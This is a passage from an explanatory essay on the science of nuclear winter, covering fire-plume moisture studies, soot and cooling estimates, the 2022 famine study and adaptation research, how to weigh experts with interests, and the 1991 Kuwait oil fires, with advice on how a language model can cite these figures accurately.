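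They then repeated the Los Alamos case with and without moisture. They used the temperature profile of Reisner's atmosphere and estimated the fire's strength from his fuel load. Burning 9.1 kilograms of fuel per square metre in about an hour, at 15 million joules per kilogram, releases close to 40 kilowatts per square metre. In dry air, soot from this fire settled at about 5 kilometres. At 70 per cent relative humidity, it rose to 12 kilometres, the bottom of the stratosphere in that atmosphere. The plume reached that height whenever the humidity was above about 50 per cent, and behaved as it did in dry air only at 20 per cent or less.

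This is a serious problem for the Los Alamos result, because the moist plume reached the stratosphere with Reisner's low fuel load and without assuming a denser city. The runs with extra fuel have the same problem, since they were just as dry. The steady 6 per cent in the last column of the table may reflect the missing water rather than how firestorms behave.

But the Berkeley study treated soot as a passive tracer that rain could not remove, so it doesn't provide a new figure for soot. If the plume lifts all of the 3.7 Tg emitted in the Los Alamos simulation except what rain removes, 3 Tg are left when rain removes 20 per cent, which is fairly close to the Rutgers figure, and about 0.4 Tg when it removes 90 per cent. If the emission factor was also 10 to 100 times too high, both amounts shrink by the same factor. Anyone who still expects little cooling from this war has to argue that rain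 would remove much of the soot or that the fires would produce little of it, because the argument that a dry plume wouldn't rise high enough has largely failed.

The Livermore group had included moisture two years earlier in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), which simulated individual plumes with a weather model and passed the results to a global climate model. When the fires burned 1 g/cm² of fuel, the soot stayed low and soon washed out, with no effect on the global climate. When 100 fires each burned 16 g/cm² at the same time and behaved like the great wartime firestorms, soot reached the stratosphere and the surface cooled. In the intermediate runs, the shift between these outcomes occurred at about 5 g/cm². With latent heat switched off in the model, the soot settled at about 8 kilometres instead of 15.

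With a fuel load of about 1 g/cm², the soot stays low in the Livermore results but reaches the stratosphere in the Berkeley results. The speed of burning probably explains the apparent conflict. Livermore's weakest fire gave off 10 kilowatts per square metre, a quarter of the Berkeley fire's output and about what the same fuel would release if it burned over four hours instead of one. Even with a perfect map of the fuel, researchers would still need to know how fast a bombed city burns.

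The Livermore study used the Rutgers figure of 5 Tg of soot per 100 fires, so it can't settle how much soot the fires make. A language model can cite it as separate evidence on how high the soot rises and how long it stays up, but should not count it as a second estimate of the amount.

More recent work approaches the problem through wildfires, which sometimes create their own thunderclouds. Smoke from the Australian fires of 2019–20 climbed as high as 16 kilometres. *Uncovering the Drivers of Extreme Wildfire Plume Heights*, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, attributes this to the interaction between fire and atmosphere and to sunlight warming the smoke. In simulations of such fires presented in 2026, a thundercloud forms once the fire's heat output passes a sharp threshold of about 50 kilowatts per square metre. The Berkeley fire produced one at 40, so the threshold probably varies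 with the weather.

Rain may strengthen a fire as well as wash out its soot. *High-resolution simulations unravel intensification mechanisms of pyrocumulonimbus clouds* (2025) describes how falling rain drags cold air down with it, which fans the fire below when the wind is weak. The same simulations show that water in the fuel weakens a fire, because drying the fuel uses up heat. This is consistent with the Berkeley result, which depends on moisture in the surrounding air.

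Reisner's team has warned against reading too much into wildfires because the ones that reach the stratosphere are exceptional. Cities can hold ten times as much fuel as forests, and a bomb ignites a compact area all at once, both of which favour a strong plume. But a bomb also leaves broken concrete, which could weaken the fire. Wildfires are good evidence that smoke can reach the stratosphere, but much weaker evidence about what share of a burning city's soot would do so.

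### From soot to cooling

The 5 Tg of soot in the Rutgers papers starts out below the stratosphere, though people often describe it as starting there. In a widely used 2014 study, Michael Mills, Toon, Robock and a colleague released the soot between about 9 and 13.5 kilometres, a height that weather still reaches over South Asia. Sunlight heated it, and 60 to 70 per cent, or 3 to 3.5 Tg, rose into the stratosphere within a couple of weeks. In the Los Alamos simulation, most of the soot began below 9 kilometres, and rain removed 78 per cent of that low soot within two months. A fair comparison has to count the soot from the same point in both simulations, so the factor of 25 between 5 and 0.2 Tg is only a rough guide to the gap.

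The swap that Reisner's team made is also weaker evidence than it seems. Hess points out that both groups used the same climate model, with similar starting conditions. The same soot would therefore be expected to produce similar weather. The swap does show that the groups' disagreement comes from the soot they put in, but it can't show that the climate model they share is right.

That requires comparing different climate models, which agree more about the amount of cooling than about how long it lasts. *Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) compares a new simulation of a war producing 150 Tg of soot with an older simulation from another model. Global average temperature fell by more than 8 °C in both. In the newer model, the soot particles clumped together and fell out sooner, but the effect on climate was no smaller.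 However, both models come from one research group and used the same assumed soot.

The Livermore group simulated 5 Tg of soot with its own climate model and found that the soot affected sunlight for about 4 years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier simulations. The duration matters because 15 years of poor harvests would be a much worse disaster than 4.

The burning of Japanese cities in 1945 is a weak test of the nuclear winter theory. American bombers burned 461 square kilometres in 69 cities between February and August. Robock and Zambri (2018), in *Did smoke from city fires in World War II cause global cooling?*, could not formally detect any cooling, because the records of smoke, sunlight and temperature are all too uncertain. The 100-bomb war would burn nearly three times that area, probably in days rather than six months. A user who points out that the Second World War caused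 no nuclear winter is therefore raising a reasonable question, but the failure to detect cooling counts only slightly against the theory.

At the low end, the National Academies committee considers it well understood how small an amount of smoke would cool the planet by less than a tenth of a degree. But it warns that climate models greatly oversimplify smoke particles, whose size and composition determine how much sunlight they block. Ozone loss is less well understood. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which 5 Tg of soot destroys 20 to 25 per cent of the world's ozone and 150 Tg destroys up to about 75 per cent. Many such studies treat the smoke as pure black carbon, and the committee expects the organic material in real smoke to change the result.

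### The links side by side

The committee judges fires and their emissions to be the most uncertain physical part of the chain. It rates the later steps, from ecosystems to economies and food, as comparably uncertain because they depend so much on how people behave. It finds that software for predicting plume heights is largely adequate, but that the fire models that supply the heat estimates often are not. This fits the contrast between Livermore and Berkeley, where similar amounts of fuel led to opposite results because the fires burned at different speeds.

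The committee recommends model comparisons in which each group of researchers passes a lower and an upper bound to the next. Climate modellers could then run their models with both the low and the high soot figures without waiting for fire scientists to agree. A language model can work through the chain in the same way, using the table below for the 100-bomb war.

| Link | Agreed or disputed | Size of the gap | What would narrow it |
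|---|---|---|---|
| Targets and weapons | Agreed for this war, because the groups share the scenario; unknown for a real war | None here; the committee's scenarios run from 1 to 2,000 warheads | Realistic scenarios from military experts, war games |
| Fuel load | Disputed | About 1 g/cm² (Los Alamos) against an implied 24–30 (Rutgers) | Surveys and maps of South Asian cities |
| Fire type and spread | Disputed | Firestorms over 13 km² per bomb, or a ring of fire around rubble; no agreed measure | Experiments on rubble, fire models for dense cities, longer simulations |
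| Soot per unit of burned fuel | Disputed less than it appears, since Los Alamos used an upper limit | 1.6–2% against all of it, which Los Alamos considers 10–100 times too high | Measurements of smoke from modern building materials and contents |
| Share of soot that gets high | Disputed; the case for low, dry plumes has weakened | 80% after rain-out (Rutgers) against about 6% above 12 km (Los Alamos) | Plume simulations with clouds, rain and real soot particles, checked against wildfires |
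| Time the soot stays up | Partly disputed | About 4 years of dimming (Livermore) against 8–15 in earlier work | Several climate models given the same soot |
| Cooling from a given amount of high soot | Largely agreed | Small between Rutgers and Los Alamos at 5 Tg, but they share a climate model | Organised comparison of independent climate models, better data on smoke particles |

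## Reading the casualty figures

The Los Alamos and Rutgers climate simulations show about the same weather when given the same 5 Tg of soot. To estimate deaths, researchers also have to make assumptions about what farmers will plant, whether governments will let food cross their borders, and who will eat when there isn't enough. These assumptions can change the estimate by billions of deaths, and news reports usually leave them out.

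The best-known large figures, "more than 2 billion" and "more than 5 billion", come from a study that Lili Xia and nine colleagues, including Robock and Toon, published in *Nature Food* in August 2022.

### The 2022 famine study

Xia's team modeled six amounts of soot. The first five rows below cover wars between India and Pakistan. The last covers a war of the United States and its allies against Russia, with attacks on seven countries, including China and Japan.

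| Soot (Tg) | Weapons on urban targets | Size of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.43 billion | 21% |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.08 billion | 31% |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.51 billion | 37% |
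| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.34 billion | 80% |

The shares are out of 6.7 billion, the 2010 population of the countries in the study.

The team took its war scenarios and soot amounts from earlier papers by the Rutgers group. It used a climate model to calculate the cooling over farmland, which ranged from 1.5 °C with 5 Tg of soot to 14.8 °C with 150 Tg, and a crop model to calculate the resulting yields of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat. It applied the average loss for these four crops to all others, estimated livestock production from the loss of grass and feed, and used a separate model for sea fish. In the simulations, crop production fell by about 7 per cent in the first five years at 5 Tg, by up to half at 47 Tg, and by around 90 per cent in the worst years at 150 Tg.

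The remaining assumptions are about people:

- Countries stop trading food with one another.
- People eat half of the grain that livestock now get, and animals eat the other half.
- Stored food runs out in the first year.
- Farmers go on planting the same crops in the same places.
- Each country gives 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many of its people as it can, and nothing to anyone else.

The column of people without food counts those who would get nothing if the food went only to as many people as it could keep alive. Dividing food this way keeps the number of deaths as low as possible. At 150 Tg, equal shares of the world's remaining food would give each person roughly 530 kilocalories per day, and nearly everybody would starve. The study's assumption about how countries divide their food is therefore optimistic, while its assumptions about trade and farming are pessimistic.

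It also relies on one climate model, one crop model and one fishery model, with a single climate run for each amount of soot above 5 Tg. At 5 Tg, six other crop models gave somewhat larger losses on average, so the team's crop model doesn't seem to exaggerate the damage, at least for the smallest war.

### People without food, and deaths

Xia's team wrote that more than 5 billion people "could die". The news release, *Nuclear war would cause a global famine and kill billions, study finds* (2022), changed this to "would die of hunger". Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* was more careful and put 5 billion people "on the brink of death" in a worst case. The confusion continued in an article for Mexican readers, *El devastador número de muertes que provocaría una guerra nuclear mundial* (Gutierrez, 2026). Its headline refers to a number of deaths, but its summary describes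 more than 5 billion people without enough food.

Counting these people as dead is reasonable, since somebody who gets no food will die. "Without enough food" is too weak, because many of the people the study counts as fed would be underweight. The more serious change is from "could" to "would", which drops the conditions that countries stop trading, farmers don't adapt and the war produces 150 Tg of soot.

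A language model should also not add the two columns of deaths together. Xia's team didn't subtract people killed by the explosions from the population that needs food. At 150 Tg, the United States, Russia and China each lose about 99 per cent of their food, so nearly everyone who dies in the bombing there is also counted among the people without food. Adding 360 million to 5.34 billion would count most of those people twice.

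A model also should not scale the figure up to today's population. That would give 6.4 billion (80 per cent of 8 billion), a number Xia's team did not calculate, and it would ignore the fact that farmers now grow more food than they did in 2010.

### Trade, feed and waste

In the smallest war, the 255 million people without food go hungry more because trade stops than because harvests shrink. In the study, once people eat half of the feed grain, 13.5 per cent more food is available for human consumption worldwide than in 2010, even after the cooling. The people who go without live in countries that can't grow enough for themselves. Xia's team also calculated that if trade stopped in an ordinary year, with no war and no change in what animals eat, about 5 per cent of the population, or roughly 350 million people, would have no food.

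The war would still be to blame, since the team expects exporting countries to close their borders because their harvests have fallen. But a model would misrepresent the study by telling a user that cooling from 5 Tg of soot would destroy the food of 255 million people, because the same cooling could leave everyone fed if borders stayed open.

At 47 Tg, harvests matter much more, and the table lists 2.5 billion people without food. Yet the same study finds there would still be enough food for everyone if people ate all the feed grain, wasted nothing at home and shared food worldwide.

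A rough calculation from the study's averages shows how much each change contributes. In 2010 people ate about 2,310 kilocalories a day. At 47 Tg, with half of the feed grain going to people and the usual household waste of about 20 per cent, the world average falls to about 1,460. Shared across borders, that is enough to give 1,911 kilocalories to roughly three-quarters of the population, which leaves about 1.6 billion people without food instead of 2.5 billion. If households also stopped wasting food, the average would rise to about 1,830 and the number without food would fall to around 0.3 billion. The other half of the feed grain would cover the rest. (The contributions would differ if the changes came in another order.)

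Human response matters as much as soot in this part of the table. Increasing soot from 5 to 47 Tg adds about 2.3 billion people to the toll if the human response stays the same, while moving from no trade to perfect sharing at 47 Tg removes 2.5 billion.

The scenario in which food is shared perfectly isn't a forecast either. Xia's team points out that 720 to 811 million people were undernourished in 2020, even though the world produced more than enough food. A government that fears famine at home will probably share less than governments did in 2020.

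At 150 Tg, these measures help much less because feed grain fails along with the other crops. Eating all the food that households now waste reduces the death toll only from 5.34 to 5.08 billion. To feed most people after a war that large, countries would have to produce food in new ways.

### Adaptation and emergency foods

A 2022 forum post, *That one apocalyptic nuclear famine paper is bunk*, attacked the study for assuming that farmers would keep planting the same crops on the same amount of land. The writer argued that people would switch to hardier crops, clear land in the tropics and do whatever else was necessary. Some readers replied that farmers might be unable to get the right seed or repair their machinery.

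The criticism is accurate about what the study leaves out, but the omission isn't intentionally misleading. Xia's team said it had not considered new crop varieties, greenhouses or alternative foods, and thought it would be hard to make all these changes in time for the second year. The study's figures describe what happens if farming doesn't adapt, and an AI system can say so in a few words.

*Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) calculates what adaptation could achieve in the 150 Tg case. Several of the researchers work for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies emergency food supplies. The team simulated ten years of food production month by month, adding one measure after another. The table gives the share of people who could get 2,100 kilocalories a day when food is scarcest.

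| Measures, each added to those above | No food trade | Food trade continues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | |
| Less waste; feed and biofuel crops go to people after a delay | 29% | 52% |
| Rationing of stored food and meat for the coldest years | 37% | |
| People's minimum needs come before animal feed and biofuel | 51% | 69% |
| Emergency foods on a large scale | 68% | 109% |

The emergency foods are cold-tolerant crops in the tropics, seaweed, cheap greenhouses, sugar from wood and other plant fibre, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. With all of these and continued trade, the world would have 9 per cent more food than it needs. Based on the 2020 population of about 7.8 billion, the number of people without food in the no-trade column ranges from about 6.6 billion to about 2.5 billion.

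The highest figure, 15 per cent, is close to the 19 per cent that Xia's team found under similar assumptions. The agreement is a weak check, however, because Rivers and colleagues took their crop-loss estimates from Xia's team. If those estimates are wrong, both results are wrong in the same direction.

The figures in the bottom row depend on very large-scale production and construction soon after a nuclear war. Seaweed farms would need about 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope a day, some 300 times what factories made in 2016, and 190 million hectares of greenhouses would have to be built. Rivers and colleagues also assume that governments and industry spend $30 million to $300 million on research and trial plants before the war. They leave out wrecked infrastructure, continued fighting, economic collapse, and the loss of trade in fertiliser and seed. They call the result a best case and treat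 each percentage as an upper limit on how many people would survive.

Trade may be the hardest part to predict. Governments banned food exports during the rice crisis of 2007–08, at the start of the COVID pandemic in 2020, and after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and all of those shocks were tiny compared with a nuclear winter. Rivers and colleagues think most food trade would probably stop unless countries had agreed beforehand to keep it going. They expect some trade to survive, since countries such as Australia and Argentina would still have food to sell. Neither team modelled such partial trade, though it seems more likely than full trade or none.

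More recent research has examined individual measures. In *Strategic crop relocation could substantially mitigate nuclear winter yield losses*, Blouin, Rivers and colleagues (2025) found that changing where farmers grow each crop could roughly double food production in the worst years of a severe nuclear winter. That could save billions of lives, but if production had fallen to a tenth of normal, doubling it would still leave it at only a fifth.

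Better-adapted varieties of a single crop seem to help much less. *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes*, a study of maize, puts the loss at 7 per cent for 5 Tg and 80 per cent for 150 Tg, close to the results of Xia's team. Planting faster-maturing maize in the cold years would raise production by about 10 per cent over the recovery period, provided that farmers could get the seed. But ultraviolet light would reduce it by up to another 7 per cent, with the worst damage six to eight years after the war. Xia's team could not include that damage in its crop model.

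*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers a more extreme case, in which the United States can't farm at all. It concludes that American industry could probably feed the country with some advance warning, largely by growing bacteria on natural gas, though people would also need other foods or supplements. The calculation assumes that today's factories, pipelines and supply chains still work. The result could therefore apply to the United States after a war in South Asia, but not after the war in the last row of Xia's table, which would destroy many of those factories.

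Other omissions make the published tolls too low. Xia's team didn't count shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination, or the effects of cold and darkness on pollinating insects. In *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, October 2026), the security scholar Nick Ritchie argues that even a limited nuclear exchange could set off failures of water, power, trade and finance far from any explosion. He notes that researchers have studied these failures much less than blast or climate. Nobody has combined them with crop relocation and emergency foods in one estimate, so it isn't clear whether 5 billion is too high or too low for a war that did produce 150 Tg of soot.

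The crop figures also have a more basic uncertainty, because scientists developed most crop models for today's climate or a warmer one and have not calibrated them for the dim light of a nuclear winter. Researchers in Pennsylvania were still growing plants under such light in early 2026 to find out how they respond.

### The war behind "more than 2 billion"

Suppose a user writes, "One study says a war between India and Pakistan would starve 2 billion people, and Los Alamos says it would hardly change the weather. Which is right?"

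The two studies are about different wars. In Xia's simulations, more than 2 billion people go without food only when at least 250 bombs of 100 kilotons each are used. Those 250 bombs have almost 17 times the total explosive power of the 100 bombs in the war that Los Alamos simulated. The first row of Xia's table matches the Los Alamos war, and it lists 255 million people without food.

*Rapidly expanding nuclear arsenals in Pakistan and India* (Toon, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) describes the larger war, a hypothetical conflict in 2025 in which each country has 250 weapons. India keeps 100 back to deter China, about 25 fail, and 25 hit isolated bases or factories, which leaves 100 for targets in Pakistani cities. Pakistan sets aside 50 small battlefield weapons, loses 30 to failures and uses 20 on isolated targets, which leaves 150 for targets in Indian cities.

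Toon and colleagues gave reasons for these numbers but could not do the same for the bombs' yields. They wrote that the real yields are unknown, so they tried 15, 50 and 100 kilotons. The largest yield that either country has tested is about 45 kilotons. *Rapid Expansion of Nuclear Arsenals by Pakistan and India*, an abstract of the same research, describes yields of a few hundred kilotons as speculative. In Xia's table, raising the yield from 15 to 100 kilotons with the same number of bombs increases the number of people without food from 926 million to 2.08 billion. More than half of the headline figure therefore depends on a yield that neither country has demonstrated.

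In the row with 2.5 billion, 500 weapons of 100 kilotons hit urban targets. That is every weapon the two countries have in the 2025 scenario, so none can fail or be held in reserve. The 4,400 weapons in the last row are more than twice as many as in the largest scenario the National Academies committee drew up, and Rivers and colleagues describe the resulting 150 Tg as a worst plausible case.

The Los Alamos result still bears on the larger war, because the 37 Tg of soot comes from the Rutgers group's method for estimating fuel and smoke, which Los Alamos disputes. If that estimate were too high by the same factor of 25 as in the smaller war, the actual amount would be about 1.5 Tg, less than in any row of the table. This extrapolation is crude, because larger bombs start larger fires and Los Alamos never simulated them. An AI model can tell the user that the Los Alamos study gives a reason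 to doubt the figure of 2 billion, but not that the study refutes it.

Xia's team describes its war scenarios as illustrations and notes that other countries could produce the same amounts of soot. A user who asks about a war between China and the United States could therefore use the famine column, if there were a good estimate of the soot. The column of direct deaths wouldn't help, because direct deaths depend on which cities the bombs hit.

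### From none to everybody

Toon lectured on nuclear winter at Stanford University on 13 October 2026. According to the announcement, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), estimates of deaths in a nuclear war "range from none to Earth's population". Without the context that "none" is for the case in which no nuclear weapon ever explodes, this sounds as if scientists know nothing. The range covers every possible future, including peace, so a model shouldn't present it as the uncertainty about any particular war.

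The announcement also estimates, roughly, that explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as fallout. Environmental change and the breakdown of society could kill about ten times as many as the explosions, "approaching the population of the planet". This agrees fairly well with Xia's table, where the number of people without food is between 9 and 18 times the number of direct deaths. However, the agreement doesn't add much evidence, because Toon co-wrote Xia's study.

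Before quoting any casualty figure, a model should be able to answer five questions about it. The top of Toon's range is a useful test:

1. **Which war?** The answer should include the number of weapons, their size and their targets. The announcement mentions only explosions in populated areas.
2. **How much soot?** The announcement gives no amount.
3. **How do people respond?** Here society breaks down and agriculture may collapse worldwide. Xia's team assumed that every country would go on farming and would ration its food efficiently.
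4. **Does the figure count deaths or people at risk?** It counts deaths, and the announcement gives blast and fallout separately.
5. **By when?** The announcement doesn't specify a period. Xia's figures are for the end of the second year.

A model can report Toon's top figure as what a leading researcher in the field considers possible, but it shouldn't present that figure alongside 5.3 billion as though both were calculated results.

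## Weighing experts who have interests and track records

People who cannot judge a fire simulation can still judge the experts who ran it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson should choose between two experts who contradict each other, and listed five kinds of evidence that could help:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
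- how qualified judges rate them, including through degrees and posts
- their interests and biases
- their track records

A language model has some advantages over Goldman's layperson, since it can read both sides' papers and redo the simpler calculations. But its training text on nuclear winter repeats a few results many times, so it is bad at judging how many experts reached the same conclusion independently.

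### Arguments and credentials

According to Goldman, an argument can persuade a listener directly, when she checks its premises and sees that they support the conclusion. It can also persuade her indirectly. If she can't check anything, she may still notice that one expert keeps answering the other's points and gets no answers in return, and infer that this expert knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor guide, because people can learn to debate well without knowing the subject.

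In the 1980s the indirect test favoured the scientists who predicted nuclear winter. In *Nuclear winter*, a study of the politics on both sides, Martin (1988) pointed out that the critics had no models of their own and mostly listed flaws in other people's. That changed in 2018, when Reisner's team at Los Alamos published its own simulations. In the 2019 exchange, the team also corrected its critics about the wind, ran new simulations with more fuel, and conceded that water in the plume needed more research. Someone judging only by how each side argued could easily favour Los Alamos, but the concession about water matters more than the correction about wind, because later work found that moist plumes rise much higher than dry ones. A language model can recognise this if it follows the physics, but it can't rerun the fire simulation, so it still has to take part of the argument on trust.

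Some philosophers doubt that laypeople can do even this much. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls it extremely unpromising for a novice to assess the disputed issue herself, because the experts' training gives them a large advantage. It is also sceptical that she can reliably assess the experts. The objection is weaker for an AI system that can follow a fuel calculation, but it's still a good reason for the system to keep its confidence in these assessments modest.

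Goldman treats a degree or a post as certification by established experts that somebody has mastered their methods. Scientists in all three groups have such credentials, so credentials can't decide between Rutgers, Los Alamos and Livermore overall. They help more with individual steps of the analysis. Reisner's team has more experience simulating explosions and fires, and Robock and Toon have more with smoke and climate. A climate scientist's opinion on how rubble burns therefore deserves less weight than her opinion on monsoons.

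Questioning a critic's credentials is a poor way to answer their argument. In the 1980s, Russell Seitz published an article that attacked nuclear winter as politicised science. As Martin recounts, Richard Turco, lead author on the 1983 paper, replied that Seitz was a stock investment consultant who had never been principal author of a peer-reviewed scientific work. Martin found this inaccurate on at least some points, since Seitz was an associate of Harvard's Center for International Affairs and had published such work. Turco and his co-authors also gave a much better reply, in which they defended their peer review and cited studies that supported them.

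### Interests on both sides

Ross finds that scientists' opinions on nuclear winter have mostly divided by employer. Those at universities and civilian agencies tend to expect severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories tend to dispute it. He attributes this to the laboratories' stake in the question. They design weapons suited to a first strike, and those weapons would lose much of their purpose if Sagan was right that such a strike would also ruin the attacker. In the 1980s, when Edward Teller of Livermore was accusing Sagan of propaganda, the laboratories also stood to gain from President Reagan's military build-up.

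Ross also criticises the laboratories' conduct. He writes that their scientists don't collaborate with civilian colleagues, who learn about the work only from talks and publications. He says the laboratory scientists call these colleagues "the nuclear winter community" and hint that their motives are political, but don't mention their own employers' interests. He quotes Manvendra Dubey of Los Alamos, who spoke to the National Academies committee in September 2023. When asked how smoke settles out of the air, Dubey moved on to national security and said that scientists should be "very even handed". Ross takes this as a preference for moderate estimates regardless of the evidence. That reading is possible, but a few improvised sentences from one scientist are weak evidence of a laboratory's preferences.

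The opposite charge is that the scientists who predict severe cooling are really after disarmament. They openly favour it. In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan (1983) called for cutting the world's arsenals to a small percentage of their size, below the level that could cause a climatic catastrophe. In *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024) reviewed the scientific studies up to 2020 and found similar appeals in the newer ones. For example, Robock and two colleagues wrote that "only nuclear disarmament will completely remove the possibility" of an environmental catastrophe.

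The funding is just as mixed. According to Scouras and colleagues, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons laboratories, funded both the Los Alamos and the Livermore study. The foundation Open Philanthropy funded the Rutgers group's 2019 work on India and Pakistan. A disarmament task force in the Swiss foreign ministry and Swedish Physicians against Nuclear Weapons each funded a European study. Ross concedes that neither side has been politically neutral, and he made his own case in the magazine of the Arms Control Association, which campaigns on the subject. Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what a layperson should do when all the experts may be biased, and suggests that this is usually the case.

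### What an interest does to testimony

An interest makes an expert's testimony less informative. The likelihood ratio measures by how much. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a neutral expert has an 80 per cent chance of reporting that a certain war would cause little cooling if that is true, and a 20 per cent chance if it is false. The first chance is four times the second, so a listener who was 50 per cent confident in the claim should become 80 per cent confident after hearing the report. An expert whose employer hopes for little cooling might have a 95 per cent chance of reporting it if it is true and a 60 per cent chance if it is false. The ratio is then about 1.6, and the same listener should move only to 61 per cent.

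On the same figures, a statement against interest is unusually strong evidence. The interested expert would report severe cooling 40 per cent of the time if cooling were really severe and 5 per cent of the time if there were little. That ratio of 8 is twice the ratio for a neutral expert's report of severe cooling. The Livermore study therefore deserves more attention than Ross's division by institution would give it, because a weapons laboratory funded by the nuclear weapons agency found that soot would reach the stratosphere and cool the planet if the burning cities held enough fuel.

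Results from Livermore also varied in the 1980s. Michael MacCracken, who later led its forecasts for Kuwait, co-wrote two studies with Energy Department funding. Scouras and colleagues class one with the severe early predictions and the other with the milder results. On the disarmament side, the president of the Council for a Livable World, an arms-control group, described the publicity for nuclear winter as the "worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public in my memory", according to *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a hostile blog post. His complaint was about the publicity, so it provides little evidence about soot.

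Interests can have a large effect on research conclusions. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs that found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap could come from companies choosing to study their more promising drugs. Two recent studies that disagree with each other are not enough to calculate such a figure for the weapons laboratories.

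None of this refutes an argument, because an argument does not depend on anyone's word. A reader can check the wind speed in Reisner's simulation by looking at its settings, whatever interest Los Alamos has in the result. Robock's wish for disarmament is likewise not evidence of how much timber there is in Karachi. He may want disarmament because of his findings, since a scientist who calculates that billions would starve has good reason to want fewer weapons. Scouras and colleagues also describe the reverse, in which some people became sceptical of the science because they disliked the proposed policies.

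A language model can apply this test fairly well, because funding and employment are usually on record. But it may apply the test to only one side. A user who distrusts weapons laboratories will bring up their interests and not those of the Rutgers group, and a model that follows the user's lead will discount only the laboratories' evidence. Bias shared by a whole field is harder to find. Goldman notes that a research community may exaggerate its evidence to attract funding, and that outsiders will struggle to detect this.

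### The estimates of 1983 and their revision

Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence. To build one that a layperson can check, an expert has to make claims that only experts can judge at the time but that anybody can check later. His example is an eclipse predicted for a certain day in 2130. Only astronomers can work out the prediction now, but anyone in the right place that day can see whether it was correct.

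Nuclear winter has never been tested by observation. When people say that the 1983 predictions were wrong, they mean that later models gave different results, which is a weaker test.

The track record is still informative. In *Nuclear Winter* (1983), Turco, Toon and colleagues called their results "necessarily imprecise", but Martin argues that their choices pushed towards the worst case. Many readers assumed that the paper's 100-megaton war meant 100 bombs on 100 cities, but it involved 1,000 bombs and a vast number of burning cities. The paper also suggested that nuclear winter sets in above a sharp threshold, an idea that later researchers discounted or qualified. Its one-dimensional model followed conditions up and down a single column of air. The text mentioned that oceans would soften the cooling over land, but the tables and abstract highlighted the extreme results.

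Early estimates suggested that continental interiors could cool by as much as 39 °C. By the early 1990s, according to Scouras and colleagues, better models gave an average cooling over land of 10 to 20 °C. A maximum and an average are not directly comparable, but the estimates clearly came down. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, who had worked on the subject since its early days, proposed the name "nuclear autumn", but they did not accept that this meant rejecting the basic idea.

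Estimates of how long the cold would last, by contrast, have increased. In the main scenario of 1983, temperatures on land stayed below normal for about 300 days. When Robock and colleagues put 150 Tg of soot into a modern climate model in 2007, the simulated world was 7 to 8 °C colder for years and still 4 °C colder after a decade. If the newer models are right, the first scientists exaggerated the depth of the cooling, as critics say, but underestimated its length, which could matter more to farmers.

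Martin also noticed that the proponents wanted to show that the worst could happen, while the critics wanted to know what was most likely. If the proponents presented a result as a worst case, a lower estimate does not show that they made a wrong forecast. But some proponents, in Martin's account, were more active in promoting the theory in the media than in correcting the media's exaggerations.

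### The Kuwait oil fires

The Kuwait oil fires of 1991 did test a forecast about smoke. Iraqi forces set fire to the country's oil wells during the Gulf War, and crews put out the last of about 650 fires on 6 November. On 22 January, Sagan had said on the television programme *Nightline* that the effects could resemble those of the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which led to a year without a summer and to failed harvests. *A Weapon Beyond Control* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) gave the same warning with more hedging. It said that nobody could be certain, but that the danger to the food of hundreds of millions of people was likely enough to affect the war plans.

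Discover (1992) compared several forecasts with the outcome a year later. *Science* reported other forecasts, by Livermore and the British weather service, in *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted*, and oil engineers gave theirs in the Los Angeles Times article *'Nuclear Winter' Fears Unfounded*.

| Who made the forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sagan, Turco and Paul Crutzen | Smoke might rise to just below the stratosphere, dim the sun over South Asia and shut off the monsoon | Most smoke stayed near 3 km and some reached about 6 km; the monsoon came |
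| Richard Small, Pacific-Sierra Research | Less smoke, most of it rising only about 3 km | Right about the height |
| Livermore and the British Meteorological Office | Little effect on global temperature, possibly strong cooling nearby | Right; Kuwait was at times 11 °C colder than normal |
| Oil engineers | No nuclear winter, and at worst 1–2 million barrels burning a day | Right about the climate, wrong about the oil |

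The engineers were right partly by luck, because oil burned at more than twice the rate in their worst case. *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires*, based on Hobbs and Radke's flights through the smoke that spring, reports that about 4.6 million barrels a day were burning.

In *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992), Tom Sullivan of Livermore explained why the smoke stayed low. Smoke would have had to climb 11 to 13 kilometres to cause a nuclear winter. Sagan's side expected sunlight to warm the dark smoke and lift it further, a process called self-lofting. The Kuwait smoke was paler than expected, so it warmed too little to rise this way. *Discover* adds that because the particles mixed with water instead of repelling it, rain probably removed them faster.

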